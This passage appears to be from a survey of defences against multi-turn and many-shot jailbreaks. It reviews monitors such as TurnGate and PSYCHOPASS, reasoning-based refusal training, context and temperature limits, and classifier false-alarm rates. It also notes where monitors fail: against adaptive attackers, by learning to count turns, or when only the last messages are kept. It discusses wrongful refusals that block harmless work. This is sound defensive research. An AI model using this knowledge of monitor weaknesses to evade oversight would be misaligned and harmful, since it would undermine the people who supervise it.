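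A monitor also has to decide when to intervene. A chemistry student and an attacker may ask the same early questions, so intervening too soon turns away the student, but waiting one turn too long gives the attacker the missing information. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnGate, a monitor designed around this problem. Before the user sees a reply, TurnGate checks whether that reply, combined with the earlier turns, would complete what someone needs to cause harm.

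To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 400 harmful and 400 harmless samples, with 20 conversations per sample. The harmless cases resemble the harmful ones, which makes it harder to do well by refusing every sensitive subject. *One Turn Too Late* reports that TurnGate detects harmful intent much better than earlier monitors, with few wrongful refusals, and that it works on new subjects, attack methods and target models. Handling a new attack method is easier than handling an attacker who studies TurnGate and adapts to it. The 20 conversations per sample add variety but don't by themselves measure how attack success grows with retries.

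Other researchers try to disrupt the attacker's search. Many automated attacks use a judge model to score each reply and plan the next message. *D-Judge* (2026) rewrites the defended model's replies, without changing their meaning, to make these scores misleading. The average success rate of five multi-turn attacks fell to 8.6%. The attackers in this test adapted, but only automatically. A person who reads the replies doesn't need a judge model, so the result may not carry over to human attackers.

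A monitor can also appear to work for the wrong reason. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict which of 7,525 Crescendo attacks would succeed from how the topic and wording shifted during each conversation. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

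The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.991, but mostly by detecting conversation length. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of longer conversations, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. About 30% of the monitor's alarms were then correct, compared with about 22% (the share of attacks that succeeded) if it had flagged every conversation.

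Both groups in this comparison were attacks, so the study can't show how often the monitor would flag an ordinary conversation. Its most useful lesson is that developers should report a monitor's results with conversation length held equal, because a detector that has mainly learned to count turns won't help much in a real service.

Detectors that use a model's activations face another difficulty because the internal signals of harm shift during a conversation and often don't match those from single prompts, as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw similar changes in Crescendo conversations. But the signals also became more consistent as the conversations went on, so a detector trained on whole conversations might do better than one trained on single messages.

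Even tests designed for conversations may limit what the attacker knows. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), attackers may suspect that there is a detector, but they don't know which signal it uses or the level at which it raises an alarm. That is reasonable for a first test of a private detector, but a developer who wants to know how well it would work after publication needs to test it against attackers who know those details.

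### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning lets a model consider the whole conversation before it starts its reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to do this in three steps at every turn. The model first writes an assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then records a decision to comply or refuse, and finally writes its reply. In one version, it can also choose to redirect the user to something safe.

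A reply tends to continue as it began, so a sound decision at the start helps keep the rest safe. One version of the training rewards the model for making the right decision rather than for the reply, so this version depends on the reply being consistent with the decision.

*TRACE* (2026) also uses reasoning, and evaluates a conversation by how it develops over several turns. This could help with conversations about abuse, illness or crime, which may become more detailed without becoming more dangerous.

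The best evidence on retries comes from the adaptive TEMPEST attack, which succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 and 42% of requests to its reasoning version. The two models may differ in ways other than reasoning. A model samples its reasoning as well as its answer, so it may detect an attack in one attempt and miss it in the next.

### Why shorter contexts and fixed temperatures only partly help

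A shorter context window limits how many examples an attacker can use. The original many-shot attack rarely worked on Claude 2.0 with the four or five examples that fit in a very small window. But Anil and colleagues point out that a shorter window also makes the model less useful, because users can't give it long documents or large collections of examples.

Many current attacks are short. In the SafeEnd paper, the average input ranged from about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens across models, including the added refusal. The successful Crescendo attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar studied took only a few turns, and Wei and colleagues found that the last two or three messages of a five-turn attack were often enough. Removing old messages can make detection harder, because an early message may contain the clearest sign of what the user wants.

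Fixing the temperature prevents an attacker from raising it to make unlikely replies more common. But fixing it at 1 leaves the ordinary randomness in place, and fixing it lower makes the unsafe answer even more likely once the context has made that answer the more probable one, as in the two-token example. An attacker can also keep rewording a request at any temperature.

### Can a model ignore bad examples and still learn from good ones?

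People use in-context learning to give a model a glossary, a writing style or a new labelling task, so a defence that suppressed it completely would also prevent these uses.

Ackerman and Panickssery encountered this problem when they steered Llama's activations to try to make the model recognise that the invented replies came from the user rather than from itself. The attack still worked under weak steering, and steering strong enough to disrupt it also disrupted the model's normal use of context.

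The 2024 training experiments had a similar result. After training, harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, but harmless examples no longer made harmless answers more likely. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned those harmless answers, so the examples had no further effect. The test replies resembled the training replies, so the result doesn't show whether the model had also become worse at learning unrelated tasks.

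Training may be able to target harmful patterns without impairing general in-context learning. Three of the four models that Dai and Patel tested responded differently to harmful and harmless examples, even when the examples had similar wording and length. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning also stopped most attacks without reducing performance on the number task.

The hardest cases are legitimate tasks that involve harmful material. A moderation team might give a model 200 labelled abusive messages and ask it to classify the next one. The model has to learn from the examples without imitating the abuse. The harmless tasks used to test the trained Llama model and SafeEnd were mostly mathematics, general knowledge, questions about documents and ordinary conversation, which are much easier to tell apart from an attack.

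An external classifier doesn't affect the model's ability to learn from context, but it can block useful work by mistake. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 20 of which are serious attacks, and its classifier flags 0.05% of all exchanges. Even if it catches all 20 attacks, 480 of the 500 flagged exchanges are harmless. A company may accept that rate of false alarms for biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic, but not for insults.
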